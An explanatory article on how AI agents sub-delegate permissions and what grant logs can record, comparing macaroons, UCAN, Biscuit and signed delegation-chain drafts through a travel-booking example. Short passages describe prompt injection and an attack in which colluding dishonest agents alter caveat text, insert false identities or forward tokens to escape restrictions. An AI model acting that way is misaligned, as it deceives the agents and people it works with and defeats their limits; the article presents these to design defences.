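# Sub-delegation among AI agents and what a log of grants can see

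## Agents, tokens and logs of grants

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, such as searching, editing files, sending messages or paying for things. An agent that acts for somebody needs permission, usually in the form of a token, a piece of data that the agent sends with each request. In sub-delegation, an agent passes some of the authority it received to another agent. Some tokens let it do this without contacting the service that created the original token or any other server. Some proposals would use public logs to record the permissions that people give to agents, so that outsiders can check who authorised what. A log holds only what somebody submits to it, so it can miss sub-delegations made without contacting a server.

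### Why agents hand work to other agents

Agents commonly delegate to subagents because a language model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, called its context window. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, a guide to the company's coding tool, describes a subagent as a separate instance of the model with its own context window. It returns only the result of its task, which keeps the dozens of files it may have read out of the main session. Several subagents can work at once, and one that reviews finished code starts without the blind spots of the session that wrote it. However, each subagent uses additional computing. Anthropic advises staying with one agent for quick fixes, edits to a single file, or steps that each need the full output of the previous step.

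*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu et al., 2026) formalizes this advice. It treats an agent's run as a graph of steps, with an arrow from an earlier step to a later one if deleting the earlier step from the agent's history would make the later action noticeably worse. A "bridge edge" is an arrow whose removal splits the graph in two. The work on either side of a bridge can go to different agents because little information has to pass between them. Booking a flight and then a hotel is roughly like this, since the hotel search needs little from the flight search except the arrival date.

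In the paper's tests with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a single agent resolved 76.7% of the tasks in Terminal Bench 2.1, a set of command-line jobs, while three general multi-agent methods resolved between 67.5% and 71.5%. On AgentIF-OneDay, a set of everyday assistant tasks, the single agent scored 53.6, and the paper's method, which creates a subagent only where it predicts a bridge, scored 71.8. Those runs allowed at most four agents and no subagents of subagents, and relaxing the limits did not reliably help. So a bigger tree of agents does not necessarily perform better, at least on benchmarks. Agents that belong to different companies may have other reasons to delegate, such as only one of them having access to the airline.

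A subagent cannot do much without authority, and the easiest solution is to give it all of its parent's authority. Niyikiza (2026) argues against this in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*. Each delegated step needs some of the user's authority but rarely all of it, and the excess can be misused by an intruder, a hallucinating model or a prompt injection (text planted in a web page or an email that the model mistakes for instructions). Niyikiza's document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It is one person's proposal and lapses after six months unless renewed. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) likewise requires an agent that sub-delegates to restrict the new permission to the resources the sub-task needs. This narrowing is called attenuation,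 which means making a new token that permits no more than the one it derives from.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, use the term "authority drift" for the failure to narrow permissions as agents delegate them. By the time a request reaches its destination, the permission behind it has become broader, longer-lived or harder to trace than what the person granted. In their example, a retrieval agent whose job is to summarise should not inherit the right to write. *Bounded Agents* (2026) adds that recording a chain of delegations does not narrow the permissions passed along it. A log can therefore be complete and accurate even when every agent in the chain held far too much authority.

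### Alice's trip

Alice lets an AI agent, the travel planner, spend up to $500 in one day at an airline and a hotel service. The planner delegates the flight to a flight agent and the room to a hotel agent. The flight agent delegates read-only fare checks to a fourth agent, the fare checker.

Alice is the principal, the person or organisation whose authority the agents pass on. Each of the four handovers is a grant, a statement that permits one party to do stated things, within stated limits, on behalf of another. The issuer is the service that creates the original token, here perhaps the company that holds Alice's travel account. The airline and the hotel service are verifiers. Each receives a token with a request and decides whether to honour it. These roles match those in OAuth, the common standard for letting one program use an account held elsewhere. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*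 (Jones and Hardt, 2012) calls the principal the resource owner, the issuer the authorization server, the agent the client and the verifier the resource server.

The grants from Alice to the planner, from the planner to the flight agent and from the flight agent to the fare checker form a delegation chain. Its depth, the number of hops, is three. Together with the planner's grant to the hotel agent, these grants form a delegation tree, which includes every chain that starts with Alice's first grant, even chains that no agent ever uses. The planner's fan-out, the number of agents it delegates to, is two.

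Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that each trust boundary in a workflow needs its own decision, and that permission to cross one does not imply permission to cross another. By this argument, a single permission for the whole trip is not enough. An agent allowed to read a document may not be allowed to send it to someone, and one allowed to look up fares may not be allowed to buy a seat. They also note that a delegated agent can keep running after its parent has changed plan. If Alice cancels the trip at noon and the planner stops, the flight agent may still have a working token that it could use that afternoon.

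### Hashes, signatures and tokens

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always give the same hash, and even the smallest change gives a different one. If the function is sound, nobody has a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

A keyed hash is a hash computed with a secret key. NIST's *The Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (2008), the US government standard for the usual construction, specifies how to combine a hash function with a secret key that the sender and receiver share. The sender attaches the keyed hash to a message, and the receiver recomputes it to check whether anyone has altered the message on the way. *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (Sönmez Turan and Brandão, 2024) describes using the same key to produce and verify the code. Anyone who can check a keyed hash can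 therefore also forge one, and no one without the key can check it.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs with the private key and keeps it secret. The public key can check signatures but not make them, so the owner can share it with anyone. A stranger can therefore check a signed grant, but checking a grant protected by a keyed hash requires the secret key used to make the hash. Among the families of tokens that an agent can narrow by itself, Macaroons use keyed hashes, while UCAN and Biscuit use signatures.

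A hash commitment fixes a value publicly without showing it. Alice publishes the hash of her grant, and if she later reveals the grant, anyone can hash it and check that it matches. But hashing doesn't keep guessable values private, as the pseudonymous xkumakichi (2026) warns in *XAIP Receipts*, a draft format for records of agents' actions. If the hidden value is a spending limit in whole dollars, a reader can hash every number up to 10,000 and look for the match. To prevent this, Alice can hash the value together with a long random number, called a salt, and keep the salt secret until she reveals the value.

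Jones and Hardt define a bearer token as one that every holder can use in the same ways, without proving control of a key. A planner that holds one can sub-delegate without a new token by sending the flight agent a copy, which is good for the full $500. The airline cannot tell from the token which of the two agents is asking.

A holder-bound token works only if the sender proves that it has a particular private key. The best-known scheme for OAuth is the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, which ties the token to the matching public key. The scheme was motivated by token theft, and a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. Holder-binding is weaker against a willing accomplice, since the planner can sign requests that another agent has composed. Surapani and colleagues also observe that control of a key does not prove that the model chose its action for an authorised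 purpose.

### How a grant log works

A grant log is an append-only public record of grants that outsiders can check for tampering. It is modelled on Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to recognise websites. A certificate, signed by a certificate authority, ties a domain name to a public key. An authority that makes a mistake or is hacked can sign a certificate that the domain's owner never requested. Authorities therefore submit certificates to several logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp that commits its operator to adding the certificate within a fixed time, usually 24 hours according to the Certificate Transparency project. Domain owners can then watch the logs for certificates they did not request. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, an experimental IETF specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, says that the logs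 do not prevent or detect bad certificates themselves, so people who read the logs have to find them. Authorities take part because browsers effectively require it. According to Chromium's *Certificate Transparency*, Chrome blocks the connection if a certificate from a publicly trusted authority comes without evidence of logging.

Laurie and colleagues note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. Suppose, then, that a log holds seven grants and that Alice's is the fourth. The log's software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and goes on until one hash is left, the root. This structure is a Merkle tree:

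```
                 root
               /      \
           H1-4        H5-7
          /    \      /    \
       H1-2   H3-4  H5-6    H7
       /  \   /  \   /  \
      H1  H2 H3  H4 H5  H6
```

At regular intervals the operator signs the root, together with the time and the number of entries. Altering any entry would change its hash, then every hash above it, and finally the root, which the operator has already signed. (The specification puts one byte in front of entries and a different byte in front of pairs before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a point inside the tree as an entry.)

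An inclusion proof is a short cryptographic proof that a given entry is in the log. For Alice's grant it consists of three hashes: H3, H1-2 and H5-7. The airline hashes the grant to get H4, joins it with H3 to get H3-4, joins that with H1-2 to get H1-4, and joins that with H5-7. If the result equals the signed root, the grant is in the log. The airline doesn't need to see the other six entries. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of 80 million entries needs at most 27. *Right to History* (2026) cites work on tamper-evident logs by Crosby and Wallach, who put the proof for a log of that size at 3 KB. A proof of either size is small enough to send with a request.

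Consistency proofs show in much the same way that entries have only been appended to the log. A reader who saved the root when the log had four entries has H1-4. Given H5-7, that reader can compute the current root and confirm that the first four entries are unchanged and in order.

Proofs of this sort confirm that a known entry is in the log. They do not help Alice find a forged grant logged in her name, because she would not know what to ask for. Monitors are programs that fetch every new entry, rebuild the tree to check that it matches the signed root, and pick out the entries their users care about. A monitor working for Alice could alert her to any grant that names her as principal. A lone monitor cannot detect a dishonest operator who keeps two trees and shows one to Alice and the other to the airline. To detect this, readers must compare the signed roots they have received, and until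 they do, they are trusting the operator. Laurie and colleagues leave the method of comparison outside their specification.

For grants, the verifier takes the browser's role. If the airline refuses any request without an inclusion proof for Alice's grant, the planner can't buy a ticket with an unlogged grant and so has a strong reason to make sure it is logged. If the airline doesn't require the proof, the log will contain only the grants that people chose to log. The timing would also have to change. Laurie and colleagues calculate that a bad certificate can be in use for up to twice the log's maximum delay before anyone can audit it. With a 24-hour delay, that is two days, so Alice's one-day grant could expire before anyone could audit it.

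*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) proposes something similar for agents. The user signs a receipt containing the permission's scope, its time window and a hash of the operator's instructions to the agent. The receipt goes into an append-only log before the agent starts. The aim is to rely less on the operator's word about what the user allowed. Like Niyikiza's, the proposal is an individual Internet-Draft.

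A first-grant log is a log of this kind that records only the grant from the principal to the first agent. If it holds Alice's grant, anyone can check that she let the planner spend up to $500 in one day at the airline and the hotel service. The flight agent, the hotel agent and the fare checker don't appear in it, even if no one has cheated. OAuth token exchange would send each handover through the issuer's server, but Niyikiza wants agents to avoid that round trip because they call tools in rapid succession, work across organisations and sometimes lose their connection. Under offline re-delegation, an agent makes the new token without contacting the issuer or any other server, so the agents can create the other three grants on their own machines.

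## Macaroons: narrowing a token without asking its issuer

A macaroon is a bearer token that any holder can narrow on its own machine by adding conditions before passing it on. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues proposed the design in *Macaroons* (2014) as an improvement on cookies, the bearer tokens that websites use to recognise logged-in browsers. *Intelligent AI Delegation* bases its proposed tokens for agents on macaroons, although Prakash notes in *AIP* (2026) that the proposal came without an implementation. Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher describe a working prototype in *CAPMAS* (2026), a preprint, in which several agents pass macaroons to one another.

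### The chain of keyed hashes

The issuer computes the macaroon's first tag, the keyed hash HMAC(K, n), from a secret root key, K, and a random number, n, called a nonce. A caveat is a condition that every request must meet. To add one, the holder computes the HMAC of the caveat's text with the current tag as the key, and the result replaces the old tag. The macaroon consists of the nonce, the caveats in plain text and the last tag.

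In Alice's case the travel company has K. Suppose that it puts one caveat in the planner's macaroon, and that the planner and the flight agent each add another:

```
c1 = "airline or hotel; 12 June; at most $500 in total"
c2 = "airline only; at most $300 in total"
c3 = "look up fares only"
```

T0 = HMAC(K,  n)     by the travel company
T1 = HMAC(T0, c1)    by the travel company, for the planner
T2 = HMAC(T1, c2)    by the planner, for the flight agent
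T3 = HMAC(T2, c3)    by the flight agent, for the fare checker
```

The planner receives n, c1 and T1. It computes T2 and sends the flight agent n, c1, c2 and T2. The flight agent computes T3 in the same way and sends the fare checker n, all three caveats and T3. Neither agent needs K or any contact with the travel company to do this.

When the fare checker asks the airline for a price, the airline can forward the macaroon to the travel company. The company looks up the root key for n, recomputes the tags from T0 to T3, and compares T3 with the tag in the macaroon. If they match, nobody has altered the caveats, and the only remaining check is whether the request meets all of them.

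Suppose the fare checker tries to buy a ticket. It can delete c3 from the list, but the travel company would then stop at T2 and compare that with the tag it received. The fare checker doesn't have T2. It has T3, a keyed hash made with T2 as the key, and if the hash function is sound, there is no practical way to recover the key from the hash. Rewording c3 also fails, because computing the new tag requires T2. The fare checker can use T3 to add a fourth caveat, but this can't loosen the restrictions because every caveat must hold. Adding "at most $900" would leave the $500 limit in force.

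López-Alt (2013), in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*, proved that holders cannot remove caveats even if they pool their macaroons. The proof assumes that an attacker who obtains two macaroons, one derived from the other, gets the broader one first. The theorem therefore does not cover an intruder who steals the fare checker's narrower macaroon before the planner's. López-Alt thinks the assumption may be reasonable and does not describe an attack that exploits this gap.

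Narrowing a macaroon restricts the recipient but not the sender. Madden points out in the 2024 slides *Introduction to Macaroons* that a client adds caveats to a copy and keeps the original. The planner can still spend all $500 after giving the flight agent a $300 limit.

The travel company also has to keep a running total for the nonce to enforce a limit such as "at most $500 in total", because a service tests caveats against one request at a time. The planner could allow the flight agent $300 and the hotel agent $300, and both macaroons would be valid. Only the running total, which covers every macaroon with that nonce, would keep the trip within Alice's budget. The prototype by Veski and colleagues has a similar optional caveat, which caps the number of requests that the central server will approve under one identifier.

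### Proxying, minting and deriving

Birgisson and colleagues compare derivation with two older ways for an intermediary to give a client limited access to a service. One is proxying, in which the planner keeps its token and forwards the flight agent's requests to the airline, refusing any that exceed the flight agent's limits. The planner sees all the requests but has to stay online to relay them. The airline and the travel company see only the planner, not the flight agent.

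Alternatively, the planner could ask the travel company to issue a new, narrower token for the flight agent. The company then learns of the planned delegation before the flight agent acts, and can record or refuse the request. If the flight agent later needs help from the fare checker, it also has to ask the company for a token.

If the planner derives a macaroon instead, only the planner and the flight agent know about it at first. The travel company can't learn about it until a request arrives with the new macaroon, so it has no record of one that nobody uses. The flight agent can likewise make a macaroon for the fare checker without telling the planner. Once the fare checker starts making requests, the travel company may know more about this part of the delegation tree than the planner does.

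Deriving macaroons saves time, but the saving can be small compared with the time a model takes to run. Veski and colleagues simulated chains of up to 25 hops, with a delay of 20 milliseconds for every network message. Getting a new token from the server at each hop took about twice as long overall as deriving macaroons. But when they ran their prototype ten times with a real language model, a request took 10.8 seconds on average, of which the model's computation took about ten. The remaining 0.8 seconds covered everything else, including the network and the cryptography. So for short chains and slow models, the round trips that macaroons avoid are a small part of the wait. They would matter more with faster models, or if the issuer were hard to reach.

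### Conditions that a third party checks

The travel company can check a price or a date itself, but a third-party caveat is a condition that somebody else has to confirm. For example, the planner might require Alice to approve the flight on her phone, through an approval service, before the flight agent buys it.

The planner picks a new random key, r, and encrypts it twice. It encrypts the first copy, together with the condition "Alice has approved the flight", so that only the approval service can read it. Thomas Ptacek of Fly.io calls this the ticket in *Macaroons Escalated Quickly* (2024). The planner encrypts the second copy, the challenge, with the macaroon's current tag, T1. It then adds the ticket and the challenge to the macaroon as a caveat and computes the next tag over both.

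The flight agent sends the ticket to the approval service, which decrypts it and asks Alice. If she agrees, the service makes a macaroon called a discharge, with the ticket as its identifier and r as its root key. It can add caveats, such as a five-minute limit on the approval. The flight agent sends both macaroons with its request. The travel company computes T1 while recomputing the main chain, uses it to decrypt the challenge and recover r, and then uses r to check the discharge. The flight agent can't read the challenge because it never had T1.

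The travel company needs no arrangement with the approval service and doesn't have to know what the condition was. In the 2014 paper's main example, a storage service lets a user open a file after a separate login service has confirmed who he is, without receiving his name. *Distributed Authorization in Vanadium* (2016) gives another example, in which an auditing service issues the discharge after adding an entry to its log.

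A discharge on its own could satisfy the same caveat in any other macaroon that contains that caveat. Birgisson and colleagues worry that a client might mistakenly send its macaroons to an impostor, who could then use the discharge with a different macaroon. Before making a request, the client therefore binds the discharge to the main macaroon, for example by replacing the discharge's tag with a hash of the two macaroons' tags. The travel company computes the same hash, so the discharge works only with that macaroon. The hash doesn't cover the details of the request, so somebody who copied the pair could send it again with another request until a caveat stopped them. This is one reason to make discharges expire quickly.

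### What the verifier learns

The travel company sees the nonce and the list of caveats in order, but not who added each one. In the example, c1, c2 and c3 happen to match the three grants. The planner could have added both c2 and c3 and dealt with the fare checker directly, and the macaroon would look the same. An agent can also pass on a macaroon unchanged, which makes the chain longer without adding a caveat. So the company can't work out the depth of the chain by counting caveats.

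The fare checker's macaroon contains no sign of the hotel agent's either. If both agents make requests, the company can tell from the shared nonce that their macaroons have a common origin, but it cannot know that the hotel agent's macaroon exists if that agent never makes a request. For this reason, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes an explicit record of the delegation chain, so that a service's rules can depend on who delegated to whom and within what limits, as well as on the permissions left at the end.

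Agents could write their names into the caveats. In *A project using Macaroons*, a 2024 mailing-list thread, the programmer Baldur Jóhannsson describes a "comment/blame" caveat that is always true and that the service merely logs. Veski and two colleagues require every agent to add its own identifier, which their central server checks against the intended recipients. The chain of hashes prevents later changes to what an agent wrote, but it can't stop the agent from writing something false. The researchers assume that the agents' code is honest, and they acknowledge that a malicious agent could insert the name of a more privileged one. Such an agent could also quietly forward a token meant for another agent and watch the replies. The researchers suggest having network software outside the agents' control add the names, or requiring a signature from each agent.

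*Attenuating Agent Tokens* (2026), an Internet-Draft, objects that macaroons don't make the sender prove possession of a key. That is true of the basic design, but Birgisson and colleagues describe a caveat that requires the holder to include a message signed with a particular private key. If the planner added such a caveat for the flight agent's key, the company would have evidence that the flight agent took part. However, nobody further down the chain could remove the caveat, so if each request needed a fresh signature, the flight agent would have to sign every request the fare checker made.

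Since caveats are in plain text, the agents read them too. The fare checker can see that Alice has $500 to spend, which she might prefer to keep from a program that deals with airlines. The prototype by Veski and colleagues reveals more, because its caveats include the user's original question and can include the instructions agents give one another. The researchers expect agents to filter out sensitive details before delegating, but say nobody can guarantee that language models will do so.

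### Why outsiders can't check one

As with any keyed hash, anyone who has the key to check a macaroon can also forge one, even one with no caveats. The travel company therefore doesn't give the agents K, so they can't verify the macaroons they receive. The flight agent has to trust the planner's claim that c1 is what the travel company wrote.

Veski and colleagues describe an attack that uses this weakness, in which an honest agent receives a macaroon from one dishonest agent and passes it to another. The first dishonest agent changes the visible text of an earlier caveat, which misleads the honest agent into adding a looser restriction than it normally would. The second restores the original text before the macaroon reaches the server, so all the tags are correct when the server checks them. The pair never gets more authority than the first macaroon allowed, but it escapes a restriction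 that the honest agent would have imposed. The honest agent can guard against this by adding a caveat that contains a hash of what it saw.

If the travel company gave the airline K, the airline could check macaroons by itself, but it could also forge one for the hotel. The airline can instead ask the travel company about each request, as the services do in Veski and colleagues' design, but then no request can go through while the company's server is down. Checking a macaroon therefore usually requires a connection, even though agents can narrow one offline.

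A monitor that reads a public log has no good way to check a macaroon recorded there. If the entry contains the whole macaroon, every reader gets a working token, unless a caveat requires further proof. If the entry omits the last tag, anybody could have written it. The monitor could check the tag if it had the key K, but then it could also forge macaroons, and the public would have to trust its result.

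Birgisson and colleagues call this an important disadvantage compared with signatures. They sketch a version, worked out formally by López-Alt, in which holders sign with key pairs and anyone with the issuer's public key can check the token. They preferred keyed hashes mainly for speed. In their measurements, a keyed hash took 2.8 microseconds, a signature 458, and a new key pair 54,000. Speed is now a much weaker reason. In Veski and colleagues' tests with a modern signature scheme, creating a signed token took 0.09 milliseconds and a macaroon 0.01, a negligible difference for an agent waiting for a language model.

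### Macaroons at Fly.io

Fly.io, which hosts applications on servers around the world, describes itself as the largest user of macaroons on the internet. Its earlier tokens gave access to everything in a customer's account. With macaroons, a customer can narrow a token for a whole organisation to, say, reading one application's data, without waiting for Fly.io to create a role for it.

Customers rarely narrow their tokens. About two years after the launch, Ptacek reported in *Operationalizing Macaroons* (2025) that users "don't really take advantage of token features". The company's own software narrows tokens far more often. Ptacek gives no figures for either group, and the company's token database couldn't supply them, because tokens are narrowed without contacting it. The database stores one root key for each customer organisation and a list of revoked nonces, and by then it took up only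 a couple of dozen megabytes.

Part of the reason may be that the tools are awkward. In *Example of token attenuation*, a thread on Fly.io's forum, a customer asked for a token that could only list and create web certificates, but Fly.io had no caveat for certificates yet. The workaround took two tokens, and Fly.io's command-line program would report an error even after creating a certificate, because it then tried to read something the token didn't cover. In another thread, *How to create attenuated token with practical validity longer than 10½ min?*, from January 2026, a customer had narrowed a token for a program that starts and stops machines, and believed that it expired within minutes. Another user guessed that the customer had been inspecting the short-lived login token by mistake. An agent's software could add caveats automatically, so low use among people doesn't necessarily predict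 low use among agents. Fly.io's own programs are some evidence for this. But agents, too, can only use caveats that the issuer has defined.

Fly.io has thousands of servers and didn't want root keys on all of them. A small isolated service holds the keys, and the other servers send it macaroons to check and cache the results. A server that has cached a valid macaroon can check any macaroon derived from it, because it already has the tag from which the later tags are computed. The cache handles more than 98% of checks, so even the service with the root keys never handles most uses of a macaroon.

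To revoke a macaroon, the service puts its nonce on a blacklist, which invalidates every macaroon descended from it. Other servers regularly check for new revocations and delete the stored answers affected. If a server loses contact for too long, it deletes all of them. This works well for a stolen account, and it reaches derived macaroons that the company has never seen. But it can revoke too much in a delegation tree. If Alice's travel company revoked the flight agent's macaroon by its nonce, the planner and the hotel agent would lose theirs as well.

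Fly.io can also trace tokens back to customers. A customer's macaroon has a third-party caveat that requires a discharge from the company's login service. Software that has to restart an application at night can't get one, because nobody is there to log in. Given the customer's macaroon and a valid discharge, the verification service returns a new macaroon without the login caveat and the expiry date, which only a holder of the root key can do. The company's software then narrows the new macaroon, for instance to one machine, so that a thief can't use it elsewhere. According to Ptacek, every token used in production can be traced in some way to one that a customer submitted, and a permanent audit trail covers token operations. It helps that one company issues the macaroons, checks them and keeps the records. In Alice's case, several companies might share these jobs, and the agents might belong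 to other companies.

### For and against adoption

The main argument for macaroons is that an agent can quickly make a very narrow token for every task. Birgisson and colleagues tested a photo editor that needed one picture from another website. It took 5 milliseconds to obtain a link with a macaroon that worked only for that picture and only for a few seconds. They argue that requesting a separate OAuth token for each picture would be so slow that websites would in practice hand over a token for all of the user's photos, perhaps for an hour or more. A company can get this benefit while still using OAuth. Madden shows how OAuth's usual fields, such as the expiry time and the permitted scope, can serve as caveats.

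Ptacek wrote much of the case against macaroons before Fly.io had finished building its own. In *API Tokens* (2021), Ptacek objected that the existing libraries were poor and treated caveats as plain strings, which leaves each service to work out what they mean. Collecting discharges makes a service harder for programmers to use. A developer can also write a caveat that grants something by accident, for example if the service reads "user = Bob" and looks up what Bob may do. Ptacek advised choosing something else unless a system needed all the main features of macaroons, including third-party caveats. By 2025 Ptacek was glad that Fly.io had gone ahead, though getting there had taken more than two years.

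Madden adds that third-party caveats are easy to overuse. The company Chain once took down its own service because the program that issued its discharges couldn't keep up. Prakash objects that caveats are too simple to express time limits or budgets. This seems wrong, because the 2014 paper's examples include time limits, and a service can define any condition it can test.

A more serious obstacle is the lack of a standard for writing caveats. Within one company this hardly matters, because the same people write the caveats and the code that tests them. But if Alice's flight agent comes from a different company, it has to use the travel company's exact wording for "look up fares only", and a misspelt caveat could make the token useless. Prakash considers macaroons a good fit where everything happens within one organisation and all the verifiers are trusted. Those conditions largely hold at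 Fly.io but not for Alice's trip.

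## Signed delegation chains: UCAN, Biscuit and the agent drafts

In a signed delegation chain, each party that delegates signs the grant with its private key. The airline can check the signatures with public keys, so it doesn't need a secret that would also let it forge grants. It has to know only the first public key in advance, because each grant names the recipient's key. The signatures also show which key made each grant, whereas a macaroon's caveats don't show who added them.

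### A UCAN delegation

User-Controlled Authorization Network (UCAN) is a format for signed delegation chains in which authority starts with the user's own key instead of a company's server. It identifies every party by a decentralized identifier (DID), a name that leads to a public key. The simplest kind of DID contains the key itself.

The delegation specification for UCAN 1.0, still a release candidate, requires every delegation to have an issuer, an audience, a subject, a command, a policy, a random nonce and an expiry time, which can be "never". UCAN uses "issuer" for whoever signs a delegation, so an agent can be one. The audience is the recipient, and the subject is the party whose authority the chain passes on. Alice's trip might produce these delegations:

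```
           D1               D2               D3
issuer     Alice            planner          flight agent
audience   planner          flight agent     fare checker
subject    Alice            Alice            Alice
command    /travel          /travel/flight   /travel/flight/search
policy     amount <= 500    amount <= 300    amount == 0
expires    12 June, 23:00   12 June, 18:00   12 June, 14:00
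```

A command covers everything below it in the path, so D1 lets the planner book hotels as well as flights. The policy is a list of tests that the details of the eventual request must pass. A policy can compare numbers, match text, or apply a test to every item in a list. For example, Alice could require every passenger on a booking to be herself or her sister.

UCAN treats a comparison with a missing field as false, so a fare search that left out the amount would fail Alice's policy even though it costs nothing. The fare checker has to send an amount of zero. As with macaroons, somebody still has to add up the agents' purchases to keep the total within $500.

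An issuer can also leave the subject empty. This kind of delegation, called a Powerline, passes on whatever authority its issuer receives from anyone, now or later. It is convenient for sharing Alice's access between her phone and laptop, but someone reading it can't tell what the recipient will be able to do.

Prakash objects that UCAN depends on blockchains, cannot express budgets or time limits, and nests each token inside the next, so that the tokens' size grows with the square of the chain's length. These objections don't fit version 1.0. In that version, a DID that contains its own key needs no blockchain, delegations can set expiry times and numerical limits, and requests refer to delegations by hash instead of nesting them.

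### Sending the chain with a request

To look up a fare, the fare checker signs an invocation, a request that names Alice as the subject and the airline as the recipient. It contains the command, the search details and its own expiry time, which UCAN's invocation specification recommends setting only a few minutes ahead. It also lists the hashes of D1, D2 and D3 in order. The airline also needs the delegations themselves, so the fare checker has to keep copies.

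The airline checks each signature against the issuer's key and that the audience of each delegation is the issuer of the next. Alice must have signed D1, because she is the subject. D1 names the planner, so the planner must have signed D2. D2 names the flight agent, which must have signed D3, and D3 names the fare checker, which must have signed the request. All three delegations must be in force, so the fare checker has until 14:00. The request must also pass all three policies. Even if the planner had written "amount <= 900" in D2, Alice's limit of $500 would still apply.

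The signatures don't show that Alice's key belongs to the owner of the travel account. In an older version of the specification, Zelenka, Holmgren and colleagues note that the verifier must establish this itself, while the rest of the chain needs no outside confirmation. They also warn that a delegate can sub-delegate without alerting whoever delegated to it. They explain that nobody can be sure of knowing every sub-delegation, because that would require all the programs involved to be online. They therefore advise giving each delegate as little authority as it needs, for as short a time as possible.

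### Revoking a UCAN delegation

The revocation specification for UCAN calls revocation "the last line of defense against abuse" and says short expiry times are preferable. A service can check an expiry time offline, but it needs a connection to find out whether anyone has revoked a delegation.

Anyone who issued a delegation in a chain can revoke that delegation or any below it. Alice can revoke all three, the planner can revoke D2 and D3, and the flight agent can revoke only D3. If the planner revokes D2, the flight agent and the fare checker lose their access, but the hotel agent keeps its own. This is more precise than Fly.io's blacklist, which would cut off every agent whose macaroon shares a nonce. But a revocation has to identify its target by hash, so if the planner has never seen D3, it can't revoke D3 alone. It has to revoke D2, which cuts off the flight agent too.

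A revocation is permanent, so somebody who makes one by mistake has to issue a new delegation. Revocation can't undo a purchase, and it doesn't always end an agent's access. The specification compares an agent with two valid chains to a filmgoer with two tickets, who can still get in after the cinema cancels one. If the planner had also delegated fare searches directly to the fare checker, the fare checker could still search fares after D3 was revoked.

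A revocation also has to reach the services that would accept the delegation. The person revoking can send it directly to a single service, such as the airline, and get a confirmation. When many computers copy data from one another, there may be no limit on how long the revocation takes to spread, and a computer that hasn't received it will go on accepting the delegation. The UCAN specification accepts this delay so that the system can work offline. It recommends that services store revocations even for delegations they have never seen, since a malicious agent might hide a delegation until it wants to use it.

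### Biscuit's appended blocks

Biscuit, a project of the Eclipse Foundation, is a single token to which each holder can add a block. The issuer signs the first block, which states the token's rights, and later blocks contain checks that every request must pass. The token carries a private key intended for a single use. To narrow the token, the planner puts a new public key in a new block, signs the block with the token's private key, and replaces that private key with the one matching the new public key. The flight agent can add a block of its own but can't remove the planner's, because it never had the earlier private key. A verifier that knows the issuer's public key can verify the signatures block by block.

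The checks are written in a version of Datalog, a logic language. The verifier normally takes the token's rights only from the first block, so if that block permits reading file 1 and a holder appends a block claiming a right to read file 2, the verifier ignores the claim and refuses a request for file 2.

The signing keys are throwaway ones that don't identify who added each block, so a Biscuit chain is as anonymous as a macaroon's unless the agents use third-party blocks, which carry an extra signature. According to Biscuit's library documentation, a verifier can attribute such a block to the holder of the external key that signed it. Each block also has its own revocation identifier, so a service can reject everything derived from one block without affecting the rest of the tree.

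Biscuits are bearer tokens. A holder can seal one to prevent anybody from adding more blocks, but can still give a copy of the sealed token to another agent.

### Eight checks on an agent's chain

The Agent Delegation Chain is a proposal to build signed chains from OAuth's existing parts. Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, puts each grant in a JSON Web Token (JWT), a common format for signed tokens. An agent sends the whole chain with its request. In Alice's case, the travel company could issue the first token and the agents could make the others themselves:

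```
                DT0                  DT1             DT2
holder          planner              flight agent    fare checker
scopes          flight.*, hotel.*    flight.*        flight.search
price, max      500                  300             0
expires         23:00                18:00           14:00
number          0                    1               2
maximum depth   3                    3               3
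parent hash     none                 hash of DT0     hash of DT1
bound key       planner's            flight agent's  fare checker's
```

When the fare checker asks for a fare, the airline carries out eight steps and refuses the request if any of them fails:

1. It checks the signature on every token. The first has to match a root key that the airline already trusts, here the travel company's.
2. It hashes DT0 and compares the result with the parent hash in DT1, then does the same for DT1 and DT2. This prevents an agent from moving an existing token to a broader parent.
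3. It checks the numbering and the depth. The last token's number, 2, must be below the maximum of 3 in DT0. If the fare checker delegated to another agent, the new token would be number 3 and would fail.
4. It checks that each token's authority is a subset of its parent's. The parent must cover every scope in the child, and every limit in the parent must reappear in the child, at least as strictly. The child can't expire later or have a higher maximum depth.
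5. It checks that all the tokens are currently valid and that the expiry times never get later along the chain.
6. It checks that the fare checker has the private key to which DT2 is bound, using the OAuth scheme DPoP.
7. It looks up the tokens in a list of revocations, if they refer to one. The airline can use a saved copy.
8. It checks that the search itself falls within DT2's scopes and limits.

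DT2 must include a price limit even though the fare checker can't buy anything, because the subset rule treats leaving out the limit as removing it. The airline would then refuse the request.

Suppose the flight agent instead gives the fare checker a token with the scope "flight.*" and a maximum price of $400. The flight agent's signature is genuine, the parent hash is correct and the depth is allowed, so the first three steps succeed. The fourth fails because $400 exceeds the $300 limit in DT1. The airline would therefore refuse any request made with this token, even a harmless fare search. Under UCAN, the search could have gone through, and the looser price limit would have had no effect.

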